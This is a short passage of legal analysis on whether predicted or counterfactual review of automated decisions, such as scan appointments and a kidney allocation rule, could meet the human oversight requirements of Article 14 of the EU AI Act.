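A predicted committee contains no natural persons, so predicted review could not by itself satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act. But the article does not generally require a person to approve every decision. A high-risk system could use forecasts internally if real people could monitor it and intervene effectively. As adopted in 2024, the article also requires that, where appropriate, these people be able to override the system's output and stop it.

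Christiano's counterfactual oversight might meet this standard for scan appointments if staff could stop the system and correct individual decisions. Without those powers, reviewing ten cases out of a million would probably not be enough, but courts have not yet said what "effectively" requires. If the kidney rule fell under the article, review after the fact would be a poor safeguard, because patients could miss out on kidneys before anyone looked at the rule. The service would need people who understood the rule and could block it before it took effect, which its existing committee can do.
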